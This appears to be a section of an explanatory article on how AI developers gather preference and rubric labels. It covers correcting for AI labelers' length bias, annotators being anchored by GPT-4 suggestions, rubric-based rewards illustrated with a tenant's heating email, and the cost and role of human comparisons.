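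A random sample of pairs with both human and AI labels is better for finding such a bias. Suppose a model picks the longer response in 65% of pairs, while people pick it in 55% of the same pairs. Adding 1,000 human labels to 100,000 AI labels lowers the overall rate only to 64.9%. The developer would do better to use the 1,000 pairs to estimate the ten-point difference and correct for it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops a correction of this kind and reports that it trained better models than mixing the two sources.

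### When AI helps the annotator

A developer can also keep the human annotator and have a model help. The model might critique each response, suggest a label or list the differences between the responses. This can help the annotator catch things they would otherwise miss, but it can also lead them to change an answer that had nothing wrong with it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

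*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main task, workers read quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and marked the themes in each, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labeled each quote. Some workers saw no suggestions, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

Without seeing GPT-4's suggested labels, the majority of annotators gave only 40% of them. With the suggestions, they gave 81% to 87%, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent this. The theme "basing decisions on data" was assigned to 19 quotes with suggestions, up from 4 without. People felt more confident with suggestions but took 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds without, though part of the extra time went on answering a question about how useful the suggestions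 were.

Some of the suggestions may have been right, because annotators can overlook a theme, but the task had no answer key to check them against. The experiment does show clearly that labels made with a model's help are a poor test of that model. When Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against the unassisted labels, it scored 0.47 out of 1. The same answers scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Shared suggestions also raise agreement between annotators, as happens when annotators secretly consult the same model.

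Tamber and colleagues tried to avoid anchoring in *PrivacyAlign*, their study of AI agents that reveal private information. Annotators first recorded which response they preferred, whether each one leaked or left out information, and why. They then saw an AI analysis that listed the information in each response and marked what appeared in only one. The analysis didn't include a judgment about whether a disclosure was appropriate. After seeing it, annotators could revise their answers.

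This design is sensible because it helps with the tedious part, noticing that one email mentions a diagnosis and the other doesn't, and leaves the judgment about privacy to the person. A developer who keeps both answers can also measure how often the analysis changes people's minds. But some people may stick with a hasty first answer because they have already explained it.

AI also influenced what the annotators saw. Three language models wrote and judged the responses, and the researchers kept a pair only if all three models found a leak in the same response and at least two agreed on which response was better. The annotators therefore never saw pairs in which the models disagreed about the only suspected leak, where human judgment might have been most useful.

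### Rubrics, hard tasks and reference answers

Models have taken over much of the comparing, but vendors have hired specialists for other work. The people Dzieza interviewed for the feature on 凤凰网 wrote and applied rubrics and graded other people's. Some wrote reference answers, and others wrote out their reasoning in the style of a chatbot thinking to itself. Laboratories sometimes wanted rubrics only for tasks their models couldn't yet do, so some workers had to write "stumpers", requests that made a model fail.

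Some of these tasks take a team. In what Mercor calls "world-building", lawyers, consultants or bankers play the staff of an invented company and produce a hundred or more emails, spreadsheets and presentations. One such company was a mining business deciding whether to move into data centers. A second team uses the files to write tasks that a model fails when working inside the simulated company, then writes the rubrics and reference answers.

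A rubric becomes a reward when a language model checks a response against it. Weng and colleagues have a model answer "yes", "part" or "no" for each criterion, worth 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and take a weighted average. Suppose a tenant asks for an email of at most 120 words to a landlord about broken heating:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what is broken and since when | 3 | Yes | 3 |
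| Asks for a repair by a specific date | 3 | Part | 1.5 |
| Is polite but firm | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Makes no false claims about the law | 2 | No | 0 |

The rubric score is 6.5 out of 10, or 0.65. A program checks the word limit, and the email passes, for a score of 1. Because a list of criteria can miss how well a response works as a whole, the model also gives an overall score, here 7 out of 10. With equal weights, the reward is:

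(0.65 + 1 + 0.7) / 3 ≈ 0.78

Reinforcement learning then uses this number in place of a reward model's score. In this example, a false legal claim lowers the email's reward by only about 0.07 points, so the person who sets the weights strongly influences what the assistant learns.

A rubric costs more than a comparison but stays useful longer. If a specialist earning $95 an hour spends five hours on a rubric, it costs $475, as much as 95 chat comparisons at $5 each. But the rubric can grade every response to its prompt, including those from later models, while a comparison covers only two responses and loses value as the assistant's writing changes.

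People don't have to write the rubrics, either. Weng and colleagues had GPT-5 write theirs from the prompts alone, with no human preferences or reference answers. Training on the combined reward raised the average scores of four models by 4.7 to 8.7 points across five benchmarks of instruction following, writing and general chat. Language models can therefore write useful rubrics for ordinary requests. Weng and colleagues didn't compare GPT-5's rubrics with ones written by specialists. Specialists should have the greatest advantage where a model doesn't know what a good answer needs.

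### Whether human comparisons are becoming marginal

AI labels have probably replaced most human labels in many projects. Human-verified pairs made up at most a few percent of Skywork's training data, and Xu and colleagues needed people for only 6% to 7% of theirs. The case for replacing more human labels is that unaided people added little to Skywork's reward model, and that careful coders and recent models agreed about equally well in Nakamura and colleagues' study. Paying a generalist for a quick judgment on two answers about tax law makes little sense when a model can look up the rules.

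The case for keeping human labelers is strongest when measuring what people want. In Skywork's tests, human-verified examples improved the AI labels, and the panel of models was weaker at predicting people's votes than at recognizing correct answers. A developer that replaced every human label could still measure whether its models agreed with one another, but not whether they had all drifted from their users' preferences. Lambert expects people to remain essential for establishing correct answers and for tasks at the limit of what models can do.

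Human comparisons therefore seem more valuable as a check on AI labels than as the bulk of the training data. A check needs fewer labels, but they have to be better. Annotators should judge a random sample of pairs before they see any AI opinion, with enough time and the means to verify facts. At $5 each, a sample of 1,000 pairs would cost $5,000 and estimate the rate of agreement between human and AI labels to within about three percentage points. For questions of taste, each pair would need labels from many people, because one person's disagreement with the AI label could mean either that the label is wrong or that the person is in the minority.
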